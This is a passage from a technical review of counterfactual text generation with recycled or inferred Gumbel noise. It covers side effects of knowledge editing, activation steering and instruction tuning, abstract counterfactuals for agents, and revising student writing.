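| Llama 3 Base | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 82.0 |

Recycled noise raised the score by about nine points for Mistral and Llama 3 Base, which have no chat training, and by about two points for the two chat models. De Mijolla and colleagues suggest that the first two gained more because their answers were less alike without it. In one example, Llama 3 Base explained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and with recycled noise both answers began "Embedding is the encoding of words in the context".

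The last column adds a technique that also changes the probabilities. The model runs on several rewordings of the question at once, and the sampler draws from the geometric mean of the resulting probabilities. This takes extra computing time, and the text no longer follows the model's distribution for the user's prompt. On its own, with separate noise, the technique raised the scores by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Most of the inconsistency that these methods can remove therefore comes from the random draws rather than the wording of the question.

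Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, and temperature zero gave the highest similarity. But the temperature had to fall by about half to match the consistency that recycled noise gives, and low temperatures tend to make text worse in other ways.

In a second experiment, Mistral answered 20 unrelated programming tasks that did not specify a language and 20 unrelated requests for a list of five things. De Mijolla and colleagues drew 100 sets of noise, answered every question with each set, and measured how often two answers from the same set shared a feature of style. This rate rose from 50% to 73% for programming answers that start directly with code, from 50% to 64% for terse answers to the list requests, and from 67% to 73% for answers in Python.

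The 73% agreement corresponds to a large difference between sets of noise. With separate noise, about half of the answers start with code. Agreement would be 73% if half the sets produced such answers 84% of the time and the other half 16% of the time. So reusing a set of noise produces something like a consistent style across questions, which the researchers compare to the preferences and mannerisms of individual people.

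The drawback of reusing a fixed set of noise is that it favors certain topics and phrases and always gives the same prompt the same answer. Even with the noise fixed, two different prompts can still lead to contradictory answers.

Recycled noise is also a different causal mechanism from the one Chatzi and colleagues use. The two mechanisms assign the same probability to any given string, but they would produce different counterfactual strings. With recycled noise, a replay that inserted an extra word might return to the original wording, because a word's advantage no longer depends on its position. De Mijolla and colleagues did not use recycled noise for this purpose.

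### Access to the noise

Each of these methods requires control over the sampler. To replay a run, a researcher needs the random number generator's states from the original run and software that produces the same random numbers from them. To compare models or prompts on shared noise, the researcher must supply that noise before generating any text. People who use a model through a company's website usually can't do either.

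Responses copied from a chat window and sentences written by people come without recorded noise, so one has to infer it, as Ravfogel and colleagues do.

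## What the method found about knowledge editing, steering and instruction tuning (2024 to 2025)

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to test the effects of editing a fact in a model's weights, steering its activations, and training it to follow instructions. They concluded that common techniques have "considerable undesired side effects".

### The interventions

The experiments used two fairly small models with public weights, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, from 2019) and LLaMA3-8b (8 billion parameters, from 2024).

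The fact-editing experiments used MEMIT on GPT2-XL. One edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. MEMIT is based on the idea that certain middle layers work like a memory. When a text mentions the Louvre, the network computes a vector called the key. A weight matrix $W$ turns the key into a second vector, called the value, which represents what the model associates with the Louvre. MEMIT finds a value that would make the model answer "Rome", then adjusts $W$ so that the Louvre's key produces that value. It spreads the adjustment over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

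With one fact and one layer, the simplest adjustment that works is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - W k_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1},$$

where $k_1$ is the Louvre's key and $v_1$ the new value. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give this formula for ROME, MEMIT's predecessor. The formula also shows how side effects can arise. For any other key $k$, the output of the layer changes by

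$$\Delta k = (v_1 - W k_1)\,\frac{k_1^\top k}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the Louvre's key. If it is 0.1, the other subject receives a tenth of the push towards Rome. MEMIT's full formula is more complicated, but Suresh and Hariharan point out that it doesn't guarantee that other facts stay unchanged.

For steering gender, Ravfogel and colleagues used MiMiC. This method collects the model's activations on texts about men and on texts about women, and computes the mean and covariance of each group. To steer from male to female, it replaces an activation $h$ with

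$$T(h) = \mu_f + A\,(h - \mu_m),$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\mu_f$ are the two means and the matrix $A$ turns the covariance of the first group into that of the second. Many matrices would do this, and MiMiC picks the one that moves the activations least on average.

Honesty steering on LLaMA3-8b is simpler. It adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is meant to point towards honesty and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

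The instruction-tuning comparison used two existing versions of LLaMA3-8b, both published by Meta. The original model is the base version, trained to continue text, and the changed model is the version trained further to follow instructions.

### Continuations that had nothing to do with the change

In the main test, the original model received the first five words of a Wikipedia text and wrote a continuation of up to 25 tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 500 continuations, inferred the noise behind each one, and used the same noise to generate a version from the changed model. Almost none of this text should concern the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit would have left it unchanged.

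The paper's published 2025 version reports a normalized edit distance of 10 to 15% for MEMIT. The 2024 preprint reports how much of each continuation the two models shared before the first difference. The median was about 50% for MEMIT, 30% for steering and 24% for instruction tuning.

These numbers suggest a ranking, with fact editing the most precise, but the test isn't equally fair to all the interventions. It assumes that nothing should change, which is clearly the right standard only for the fact edits. Many Wikipedia articles are about people, and a perfect gender intervention should turn some of the men in them into women. Instruction tuning is supposed to change how a model responds to almost any text, so it is hard to say which of its effects are side effects. The interventions also acted on different models, MEMIT on GPT2-XL and instruction tuning on LLaMA3-8b.

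The results from the two versions are also hard to combine. The published paper corrects the algorithm that infers the noise. Its GPT2-XL examples differ from the preprint's, but its LLaMA3-8b examples are the same and so date from before the revision. The unchanged examples don't show whether the researchers recomputed the LLaMA3-8b statistics.

### How few changed tokens can produce these distances

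Edit distance counts the first changed token and every later change it causes, either by altering the context or by shifting token positions.

As a rough calculation, suppose an edit gives each token a 1% chance of changing, and that everything after the first change comes out different. Then 78% of the 25-token continuations stay the same. The other 22% diverge, on average about halfway through, and the average edit distance over all the continuations is 12%. This is in the middle of the published range for MEMIT.

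If the text returns to the original wording right after every change, an edit distance of 12% means that 12% of the tokens changed, or three in every continuation. The published result is therefore compatible with an edit that directly affects anywhere from about one token in a hundred to about one in eight. The true rate is probably nearer the low end, since sampled text seldom returns to its old wording for long, but the edit distance alone is not enough to determine it.

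The shared prefix is easier to interpret because it stops at the first change. If every continuation runs the full 25 tokens and each token has the same chance of changing, the preprint's medians translate as follows.

| Intervention | Median shared prefix | Tokens before the first change | Chance of a change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 50% | 12.5 | 5% |
| Steering | 30% | 7.5 | 9% |
| Instruction tuning | 24% | 6 | 11% |

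On this reading, instruction tuning and fact editing differ by about a factor of two. The rate for MEMIT is also much higher than the 1% that would explain the published edit distance. If the text never returned to the original wording, a rate of 5% per token would give an average edit distance of almost 50%. Either about three quarters of the original wording returned after the first change, or the strings in the published version stayed much closer to the originals than those in the preprint. The second explanation seems more likely, given the new examples and the corrected algorithm.

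An edit distance of 10 to 15% is also hard to interpret without reference points. The lower one is zero, the distance when the model's probabilities haven't changed. The upper one is the distance between the original strings and strings the changed model generates with fresh noise. Chatzi and colleagues made this comparison for their replays, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't report it for theirs.

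In the three-token example, two independent draws from the original model agree 54% of the time. At that rate, the median shared prefix would be one token out of 25. Real models are more certain than this at some positions and less certain at others, but a shared prefix of 6 or 12 tokens is very likely far longer than fresh noise would give. By this comparison, even the instruction-tuned model stayed fairly close to the base model.

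The experiments also lack a control that changes the weights at random by the same amount as the MEMIT edit. If random changes disturbed the text just as much, the side effects would reflect the general sensitivity of sampled text to small disturbances, and would be little evidence about MEMIT in particular.

Part of the distance also comes from the Gumbel mechanism, because a coupling designed to preserve tokens would yield smaller measured side effects for the same edit.

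The probability that a prefix stays unchanged can be computed without inferring any noise. Until a token changes, both models have the same input, so one can multiply the closed-form probabilities that each observed token stays the same. If every step had the probabilities of the three-token example, the string A, A, C would stay unchanged with probability 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.714, or 13%. The calculation is exact and requires each model to process the original string only once. It also shows where a change is likely to begin, which a single edit distance does not.

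Another option is to leave sampling out altogether. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which edits models so that they stop reproducing memorized text, measures side effects on random contexts by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

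This divergence is zero if the edit changes nothing and 0.37 for the change in the three-token example. Both models read the same context, so one changed token cannot cause others. However, a reader cannot tell from a divergence of 0.37 what the changed model would write. Pairs of strings show this, and Ravfogel and colleagues made some of their more interesting observations by reading them.

### Sentences that the intervention was meant to change

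A second set of tests used text that the interventions should affect. For the Louvre edit, the original model wrote 75 sentences about the museum, and the researchers generated each sentence's counterfactual under the edited model. In the published version, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the Louvre in Rome, compared with 60% in the preprint. With 75 sentences, chance alone could put the result anywhere from about 43% to 66%, so the two figures are consistent.

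Other details of the sentences changed along with the city. Some of these changes would be correct, since if the Louvre stood in Rome, a sentence that placed it beside the Seine should mention the Tiber instead. A new founding date would be harder to justify. Counting side effects therefore requires judging which details depend on the museum's location, so edit distance alone is not enough.

The success rate also needs to be compared with how often the edited model gives the new answer in ordinary sampling. Suppose the original model names Paris with probability 0.80, Rome with 0.01 and one other city with 0.19, and the edit changes these to 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. An ordinary sample from the edited model names Rome 70% of the time. If the Gumbel noise is instead inferred from an observed "Paris", the counterfactual is "Rome" 77% of the time. A figure like 54.6% therefore reflects both the strength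 of the edit and the effect of conditioning on the original sentence.

The researchers also generated these sentences with top-p (nucleus) sampling, but the algorithm for inferring noise assumes that the model sampled from its full distribution. The algorithm therefore treats a discarded token as if its noise had left it with a lower score than the chosen token, when top-p sampling had excluded it regardless of its noise.

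If the model stays the same, the inferred noise still reproduces the original sentence exactly, so the mismatch doesn't cause spurious changes. But it does affect the averages. In the three-token example, a sampler with $p = 0.8$ discards C and draws A and B with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22. Counterfactuals inferred from these draws as if nothing had been discarded give C about 3% of the time, whereas the changed model gives C 10% of the time when sampled from its full distribution and never when truncated in the same way. The error may be small for the Louvre sentences, but the 54.6% does not estimate how often the edited model would name Rome, with or without truncation.

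The preprint also reports a test of gender steering that the published version leaves out. In that test, 52.2% of the counterfactuals used only female pronouns. The others included texts that kept a male pronoun, mixed male and female pronouns, or had no pronouns. In some texts, the person's field of research changed along with the pronouns.

A pair of strings cannot show why the research field changed, so the new fields do not establish that MiMiC disturbs more than gender, or that the model links gender to certain subjects. The steering may have raised the probability of another field directly. It may instead have only changed "he" to "she", after which the model would have chosen a different field even without steering. Or the sentence may have gained a word early on, so that later tokens were sampled with different noise.

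The replay method of Chatzi and colleagues could test whether steering is needed to explain the change in research field. One would leave the model unsteered, replace "he" with "she" in the original text, and regenerate the rest from the same noise. If the field still changed, the new pronoun would be enough to explain it. The same check would work for the Louvre example, with "Rome" written into the original sentence by hand.

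*Sparse but Critical* (2026) similarly compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It finds the positions where the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold. It then swaps tokens between the models at only those positions as they solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, to measure how much a few direct differences affect the final answer. Applying this procedure to MEMIT would show how much of a changed sentence follows from the first changed word.

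### Fact editing in newer models

Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, which was already an old model at the time. Studies of newer models have also found side effects of fact editing, mostly without using counterfactuals. These studies usually measure locality, which Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* as how often the edited model behaves as it did before on queries unrelated to the edit.

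The closest match to the Wikipedia test is in *ALOE* (2026), which counts how often an edited model generates the same answer as the unedited one to an unrelated prompt. After a long series of ROME edits to Qwen3-8B, at most 20% of the answers stayed the same. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, kept between 33% and 58% of the answers. MEMIT lost almost all of the edited facts themselves on that model in one of the main tests.

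An exact-match rate has the same weakness as edit distance, since it counts one changed word as much as a wholly different answer, and long answers have more chances to change. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, only 37% of 100-token answers would stay the same.

AlphaEdit mathematically guarantees that an edit won't affect a sample of keys it should leave alone. It restricts the adjustment to directions perpendicular to all of these keys, which makes the change $\Delta k$ zero for each one. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments with 2,000 edits per model and reported a specificity score out of 100, based on questions about subjects closely related to the edited ones.

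| Model | Before editing | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 78.1 | 66.1 |

These results agree closely with those in the original AlphaEdit paper, so the drop in specificity is not a failure to reproduce the method. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and the test is designed to measure effects on neighbors of the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan also made up to 10,000 edits and found that performance was stable up to about 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Heavy editing weakened the models' general abilities and their refusal of unsafe requests.

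Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for why a small edit can reach so far. A layer's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They compare the change an edit makes along a direction with the normal size of the signal in that direction:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the change, $n$ is the number of sampled inputs, and $\sigma_k$ is the singular value that measures how much the activations vary along direction $k$. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. A change that is negligible in the strongest direction can swamp the signal in the weakest. In their measurements, even a single edit often exceeded the normal signal in many directions.

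This argument is about relative size, and Ren and colleagues stress that they don't assume the weak directions carry meaning. Distorting a direction has no effect on the text if the later layers don't use it. The evidence about behavior comes from their experiments, in which methods that edit weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple system that looks up new facts in an external store did better in every condition they tested.

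Most of this evidence concerns hundreds or thousands of edits, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues studied the effect of changing the location a model gives for one museum or one animal. The newer results make it more plausible that such a small edit also changes unrelated text, but they don't show how much of that text it should change.

### Steering in newer models

Evidence on steering is more direct, because researchers normally apply one steering vector at a time. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to refuse less, make fewer things up or show less bias, and measured the effects on other behaviors across 18 datasets. They summarized these side effects as entanglement, the root mean square of the changes in scores that steering was not supposed to affect.

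Every method substantially changed behaviors it did not target. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against made-up answers shifted the models' political leaning by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Social behaviors, such as flattering the user, got worse by up to 76%.

By default, the benchmark rejects any steering setting that shifts the next-token distribution at the last prompt token by an average divergence of more than 0.1 on a set of ordinary instructions. A small average shift on ordinary prompts does not guarantee that behavior elsewhere will stay the same, which is a reason to examine text as well as divergences.

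Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped the side effects more systematically. They listed 67 behaviors, such as being concise, showing initiative or admitting uncertainty, and built a steering vector for each. They applied each vector at five strengths to Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and sampled four responses per prompt at each strength, about 128,000 responses per model. Another model then scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

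Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. For example, pushing a model towards initiative also tends to make its explanations deeper and its answers longer.

The side effects of steering are often lopsided. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Measures of similarity between the two steering vectors cannot predict this difference, because they are the same in both directions. The best such measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the larger effects in 68 to 78% of cases by estimating how a steering vector passes through the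 later layers of the unsteered model.

They also ran a control with random steering vectors, which changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The measured side effects therefore come from the particular directions, not from disturbing the activations in general. The experiments with counterfactual strings lack such a control, and this result doesn't carry over to them. A judge can give two responses the same scores on all 67 behaviors even if they differ in almost every word. A random vector might barely change the scores but still change one token early in a Wikipedia continuation, and the edit distance would then count most of the sentence as a side effect.

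## Token counterfactuals that miss the meaning of an agent's action (2025)

When a language model works as an agent, software carries out its output as an action, such as a move in a game or a command to a computer. Two outputs with no words in common can amount to the same action, and the same output can be a different action in another situation. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that token-level counterfactuals are often inadequate for agents for this reason. Reusing the noise favors the observed token, even if that token means something different in the new situation.

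### The same number on a different menu

The paper's clearest example comes from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks a numbered option. Labels show what each option leads to, such as physical harm, manipulation or stealing. The agent, a small model called OLMo-1B, reads the menu and outputs a number.

In one scene, the agent chose option 0, which led to physical harm. Pona and colleagues ask what it would have done in another scene with different options. Token-level inference raises the probability of option 0 there, because the noise for the token "0" was probably large. But "0" only marks a position in the list of options, and the second scene has a different option in that position.

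The three-token example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that in the first scene the agent picks option 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only option 0 is harmful, and the agent chose it. In the new scene the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and only option 1 is harmful. The last column previews the remedy that Pona and colleagues propose.

| Option in the new scene | Fresh noise | Same noise for each token | Same noise for "harmful" and "harmless" |
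|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.107 |
| 1 (harmful) | 0.600 | 0.531 | 0.857 |
| 2 (harmless) | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.036 |

Although the agent has just chosen to do harm, keeping the token noise makes it less likely to do harm in the new scene than an agent about which nothing is known.

In the paper's example the new scene also has an option 3, which the first scene lacked. Pona and colleagues call its noise undefined and set it to zero for the comparison. This puts the token-level method at a disadvantage. An option with probability $p$ and zero noise wins only if every other noisy score falls below $\log p$, which happens with probability

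$$\exp\left(-\frac{1-p}{p}\right).$$

For $p = 0.25$, that is 5% instead of 25%. The problem is also avoidable, because "3" is in the model's vocabulary whether or not the menu lists it, and a Gumbel-max sampler draws noise for it at every step.

Attaching the noise to each option's text instead of its number would solve the problem when a menu lists the same options in a new order. It wouldn't help with a new scene, which might include none of the old options.

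### Carrying over the noise of a description

Pona and colleagues propose to move the counterfactual up a level, from the action to a description of it. Write $s$ for the original situation, $s'$ for the new one, $a$ for an action and $c$ for a description such as "harmful". The probability of a description is its average over the actions the agent might take:

$$P(c \mid s) = \sum_a P(c \mid s, a)\, P(a \mid s).$$

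The procedure then has three steps.

1. Describe the observed action, and infer the noise that would have produced this description in the original situation. With Gumbel noise, this is the familiar calculation with descriptions in place of tokens.
2. Combine the same noise with the probabilities of the descriptions in the new situation. The result is a counterfactual description $c'$.
3. Choose an action that fits. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action $a'$, given the new situation and the counterfactual description:

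$$P(a' \mid c', s') = \frac{P(c' \mid s', a')\, P(a' \mid s')}{P(c' \mid s')}.$$

In the example, the probability of a harmful choice is 0.7 in the first scene and 0.6 in the second. Because there are only two descriptions, an observed "harmful" stays harmful with probability 0.6/0.7, or 0.857. All of that probability goes to option 1, the only harmful option in the second scene. Options 0 and 2 share the remaining 0.143 in their usual ratio of three to one.

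Pona and colleagues prove that these counterfactuals average to the correct probabilities. If the agent had chosen a harmless option in the first scene, as it does 30% of the time, it would also have chosen a harmless one in the second. Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 gives back the probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

Beckers proposes a simpler way to favor certain outcomes, which lacks this property. A selection function lists the outcomes allowed in the counterfactual, and the method rescales the model's ordinary probabilities to cover only those. If the list contained only options with the same label as the observed one, the agent would do harm 70% of the time in the second scene, exactly as often as in the first, although the model's own rate in the second scene is 60%.

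### Choosing the descriptions

Someone has to supply the set of descriptions and a way to assign them. In MACHIAVELLI, the games already include the labels. For ordinary text, Pona and colleagues tried two methods. One trains a classifier on labeled examples, such as biographies labeled with one of 28 professions. The other, which needs no labels, samples texts from both situations and uses GPT-4o mini to divide them into topics and then assign each text to a topic.

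The abstract method needs only samples from the agent's model, so it also works for models whose probabilities and noise are hidden. However, it needs many samples for each counterfactual.

It also replaces the assumptions of Chatzi and colleagues, who give each token its own noise value at each position, with assumptions about descriptions. It assumes that a description means the same thing in both situations, that its noise stays the same when the situation changes, and that, once the description is known, the observed action carries no further information about what the agent would have done.

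The last assumption has the most serious drawback. In the first scene, options 1 and 2 are both harmless. Suppose the agent chose option 1 and nothing about the scene changes. The description stays "harmless", but the third step draws a new action, which is option 2 a third of the time. Token noise always reproduces the observed action when the situation is unchanged, whereas the abstract method would almost never reproduce the original wording of a long text.

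The answer also depends on which description the analyst picks. Suppose option 0 in the first scene was dishonest as well as harmful, and the only dishonest option in the second scene is option 2. Carrying over "dishonest" instead of "harmful" lowers the probability of harm in the second scene from 0.857 to 0.571. An analyst can track both labels at once, but finer descriptions bring back the original difficulty. The method is identical to token-level inference if every option has its own description, such as its number, and equivalent to running the agent again with fresh noise if all options share one description.

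### Biographies and Reddit comments

Pona and colleagues give only individual examples for MACHIAVELLI, so the measurements come from two experiments on ordinary text.

The first experiment repeats the gender steering of Ravfogel and colleagues with the same method and model, GPT2-XL. The model continued 250 biographies from their first eight tokens, and the researchers generated counterfactuals by steering it from male to female. The second experiment uses Reddit comments. The researchers replaced the last token of a prompt with the model's most likely alternative, then generated a counterfactual continuation. The descriptions were either 28 categories of emotion, including neutral, or topics found by GPT-4o mini.

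They used three measures:

- **Description changed:** how often the most probable counterfactual description differs from the observed one.
- **Description favored:** how often the observed description is more probable in the counterfactual than in a fresh run of the changed model.
- **More alike:** how often the abstract method's samples for one original text resemble each other more than the token-level samples do, according to a separate model that compares meanings.

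| Description | Model | Changed, token-level | Changed, abstract | Favored, token-level | Favored, abstract | Abstract samples more alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | GPT2-XL | 40% | 4% | 59% | 98% | 78% |
| Topic of biography | GPT2-XL | 38% | 12% | 73% | 98% | 81% |
| Emotion | GPT2-XL | 32% | 2% | 68% | 96% | 76% |
| Emotion | Llama 3.2-1B | 37% | 5% | 67% | 97% | 72% |
| Topic of comment | GPT2-XL | 54% | 27% | 48% | 87% | 82% |
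| Topic of comment | Llama 3.2-1B | 67% | 41% | 47% | 75% | 80% |

The abstract method scores best on every measure, but the first two measures test for properties it was designed to have. Gumbel noise attached to descriptions can never make the observed description less likely than it would be in a fresh run, so a score near 100% mainly confirms that the calculation works. The same classifier or topic assignment is also used both to guide the abstract method and to evaluate its results. The emotion classifier is not very accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.63 out of 1, so a change rate of 2% means that the classifier's label rarely changed, not necessarily that the emotion stayed the same.

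One pair of biographies shows how much the results can depend on the classifier. The original text described a reporter from New Jersey who founded a news website. In the token-level counterfactual, the subject earned a law degree and now edits a weekly column, and the classifier labeled her an attorney. A human reader might well still call her a journalist. The abstract counterfactual describes a public television reporter, clearly the same profession, but it shares no wording with the original after the prompt.

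For the topics of comments, token-level inference favored the original text's description no more than about half the time, which is what a method that ignored the original text would achieve. It kept somewhat more information about emotions and professions. Part of the loss may come from storing the noise by position. Pona and colleagues didn't test recycled noise, so the experiments don't show how much of the loss comes from working with tokens rather than from how the noise is stored.

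Token-level counterfactuals achieved the purpose of the steering equally well. The researchers had worried that preserving the profession might also pull the text back towards men, but the proportions of male and female pronouns were similar under the two methods.

The two methods also count side effects differently. Ravfogel and colleagues had treated changes of profession as a side effect of steering. The abstract method still registers any real shift in the mix of professions, because its counterfactuals match the steered model's distribution on average. If steering reduced the share of journalists among the continuations of one prompt from 30% to 20%, at least a third of the original journalists would have to change profession under any method with this property. The abstract method does remove most of the changes that cancel out, such as journalists becoming attorneys while equally many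 attorneys become journalists. The 40% change rate for token-level counterfactuals can include many of these, so it doesn't show that steering shifted the mix of professions by that much.

### Questions about the sampler and questions about the agent's conduct

A defender of the token-level method can reply that it is correct for a different question. If the agent's program draws tokens with Gumbel noise, and it had received the second menu with the same random numbers, it would have picked option 0 with probability 0.429. This fact about the program doesn't depend on anyone's choice of labels. The reply is weaker when the sampler works differently and the Gumbel noise is only an assumption.

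Beckers explains why such facts may be of little interest even when true. Some programs seed their random numbers with the time of day. Taken literally, the question of what such a model would have written in response to a different prompt has one answer on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. Someone who wants to know whether an agent that hurt a character in one scene would also have done so in another scene doesn't care about the clock, or about which number the harmful option had. The abstract method suits that question, provided "harmful" is the description that matters.

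The token-level method is better for checking whether an edit to a model changed a particular text, because the abstract method would rewrite the text even if the edit had no effect on the model's probabilities.

Neither method suits someone who wants to explain an agent's action by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different action. Beckers points out that a bias towards the observed output makes such a change harder to find. In the example, the new scene leads to a harmless choice 40% of the time with fresh noise but only 14% of the time when the description's noise is carried over. Fresh runs are also enough to predict how an agent will usually behave in a new situation.

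Token counterfactuals can work well for agents when the tokens have fixed meanings. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile phone network. Llama 3 8B-Instruct turns an operator's typed request into settings in a fixed format, such as the number of devices, the amount of traffic and the rule for sharing capacity. The network runs with these settings, and the model writes a report on the results. The operator may then ask what the report would have contained if the request had been different. Because the format is fixed, a value in a given field means the same thing whatever the request was.

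The agent's token noise is recorded, but the network's own randomness, such as fluctuating signals, is not. Farzaneh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer that randomness from the settings and the measured performance. They then replayed the token noise with the new request and ran a simplified simulator of the network with the new settings and the inferred noise.

In 100 test cases, GPT-4 compared the true counterfactual report with three candidates: one from replay, one from a fresh run of the real system and one from a fresh run of the simulator. It chose the replayed report as the closest match in 92 cases and the report from the real system in the other 8. Replay also predicted data rates and delays more accurately. The average error for data rates was 0.15 with replay, 0.28 with a fresh run of the real system and 0.33 with a fresh run of the simulator.

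The "real" network in this experiment was a detailed simulation, so the researchers could obtain the true counterfactual by running it again with the same random seed. Defining the true counterfactual this way favors a method that reuses noise. The experiment also doesn't separate the contribution of the token noise from other effects. A request for eight devices, a named sharing rule and ten seconds of traffic leaves little room for the model's output to vary, so most of the gain in predicting data rates and delays probably came from inferring the state of the network.

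## Revising human-written text with inferred noise (2026)

Teachers often show students examples of excellent work, but a student may not learn much from an example that is too unlike their own writing. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) try to generate a better version of the student's own text. They treat the text as if a language model had sampled it, infer the noise that would have produced it, and replay that noise under a prompt that asks for a different score.

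### The algorithm

The prompt contains a writing task, a grading rubric for one criterion (such as organization or grammar), the student's text and a score. It also includes an instruction to write a text that deserves this score and stays close to the student's. The intervention changes only the score.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and the student's text to get the logits at every position.
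2. Draw the noise of the student's token $k$ from a standard Gumbel distribution, keeping only values above $\ell_{\max} - \ell_k$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest logit at that position.
3. Draw the noise of every other token from a standard Gumbel, truncated so that its noisy score stays below that of $k$.
4. Generate a new text under the changed prompt. At each position, choose the token with the largest value of $\ell'_v + \beta g_v$, where $\ell'_v$ is the new logit and $g_v$ the inferred noise.

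The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the inferred noise pulls the new text towards the student's text. If the new text is longer, the inferred noise runs out and the sampler continues with fresh noise at full strength.

The researchers also train the model in two stages, because an ordinary chat model is poor at writing text that would earn a given score. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to produce real student texts from a prompt that states their score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of student texts on the same task to train it to prefer the one with the requested score.

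### An approximate draw for the observed token

The second step differs from exact hindsight sampling, which draws the winning score from a Gumbel distribution with location $\log Z$. McNichols and colleagues present their version as a practical variant that doesn't need the normalization constant $Z$. This saves little computation, since $Z$ is a single sum over logits the model has already computed.

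The Gumbel Machine's draw requires the noisy score of the student's token to exceed the highest logit without noise. In the three-token example, an observed C must have a noisy score above 1.95, A's logit. In the exact distribution, 24% of C's wins have a lower score, which is possible when A's noise is negative. The draw also makes the winning score depend on which token won. It averages 3.21 when A is observed and 2.98 when C is, whereas the exact average is 2.88 for every token.

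With $\beta = 1$ and the usual change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the chances that the observed token stays are as follows.

| Observed token | Exact noise | Gumbel Machine's noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.429 | 0.515 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.714 | 0.767 |

The result is still counterfactually stable, because the proof only requires noise that gives the observed token the highest score. However, the counterfactuals no longer average to the changed model's probabilities. Over many strings from the original model, A would appear in the counterfactuals 36% of the time instead of 30%.

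The error is much larger, and in the opposite direction, when many tokens have similar probabilities. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the observed token's noise should average 5.2, but the approximate draw averages only 1.3. If the new prompt then makes that token half as likely as each of the others, the revision would keep it about 50% of the time with exact noise, but less than 2% of the time with the Gumbel Machine's noise.

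### Scaling the noise

The best settings in the experiments were $\beta = 0.1$ for one dataset and 0.05 for the other, which is a bigger departure from an exact counterfactual. With fresh noise, $\beta$ is the sampling temperature, as *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) also notes, so $\beta = 0.1$ comes close to always choosing the most likely token. At that setting, the changed model in the three-token example would produce B 99.9% of the time.

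The noise inferred for the observed token is larger than fresh noise, but seldom by enough to matter at this scale. For an observed C to remain after the prompt changes, its noise would have to exceed B's by 17.9, which has less than a one in a million chance of happening. Even if the prompt didn't change, C would almost always turn into A. Scaled replay therefore lacks the most basic property of the exact method, that the text stays the same when an intervention doesn't change the logits.

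Scaled noise can still determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. For example, if two words were equally likely under the original prompt, and the new prompt gives the student's word a probability of 0.45 and the alternative 0.55, an exact counterfactual keeps the student's word 90% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, inferred noise keeps it 24% of the time and fresh noise 12%.

One could lower the temperature without losing exactness by inferring the noise at that same temperature. An observed C would then stay in 82% of draws at temperature 0.1. Another option is to separate the two things that $\beta$ controls, the pull of the original text and the amount of randomness. He, Han and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, had already done this for models that generate images and sentences by repeatedly filling in corrupted tokens. They choose the token with the largest value of

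$$\log p_v + \lambda_1 z_v + \lambda_2 g_v,$$

where $z_v$ is the correction that would reproduce the original and $g_v$ is fresh Gumbel noise. Here $\lambda_2$ acts as the temperature, and $\lambda_1$ can be large or small regardless.

### Tests on student summaries and essays

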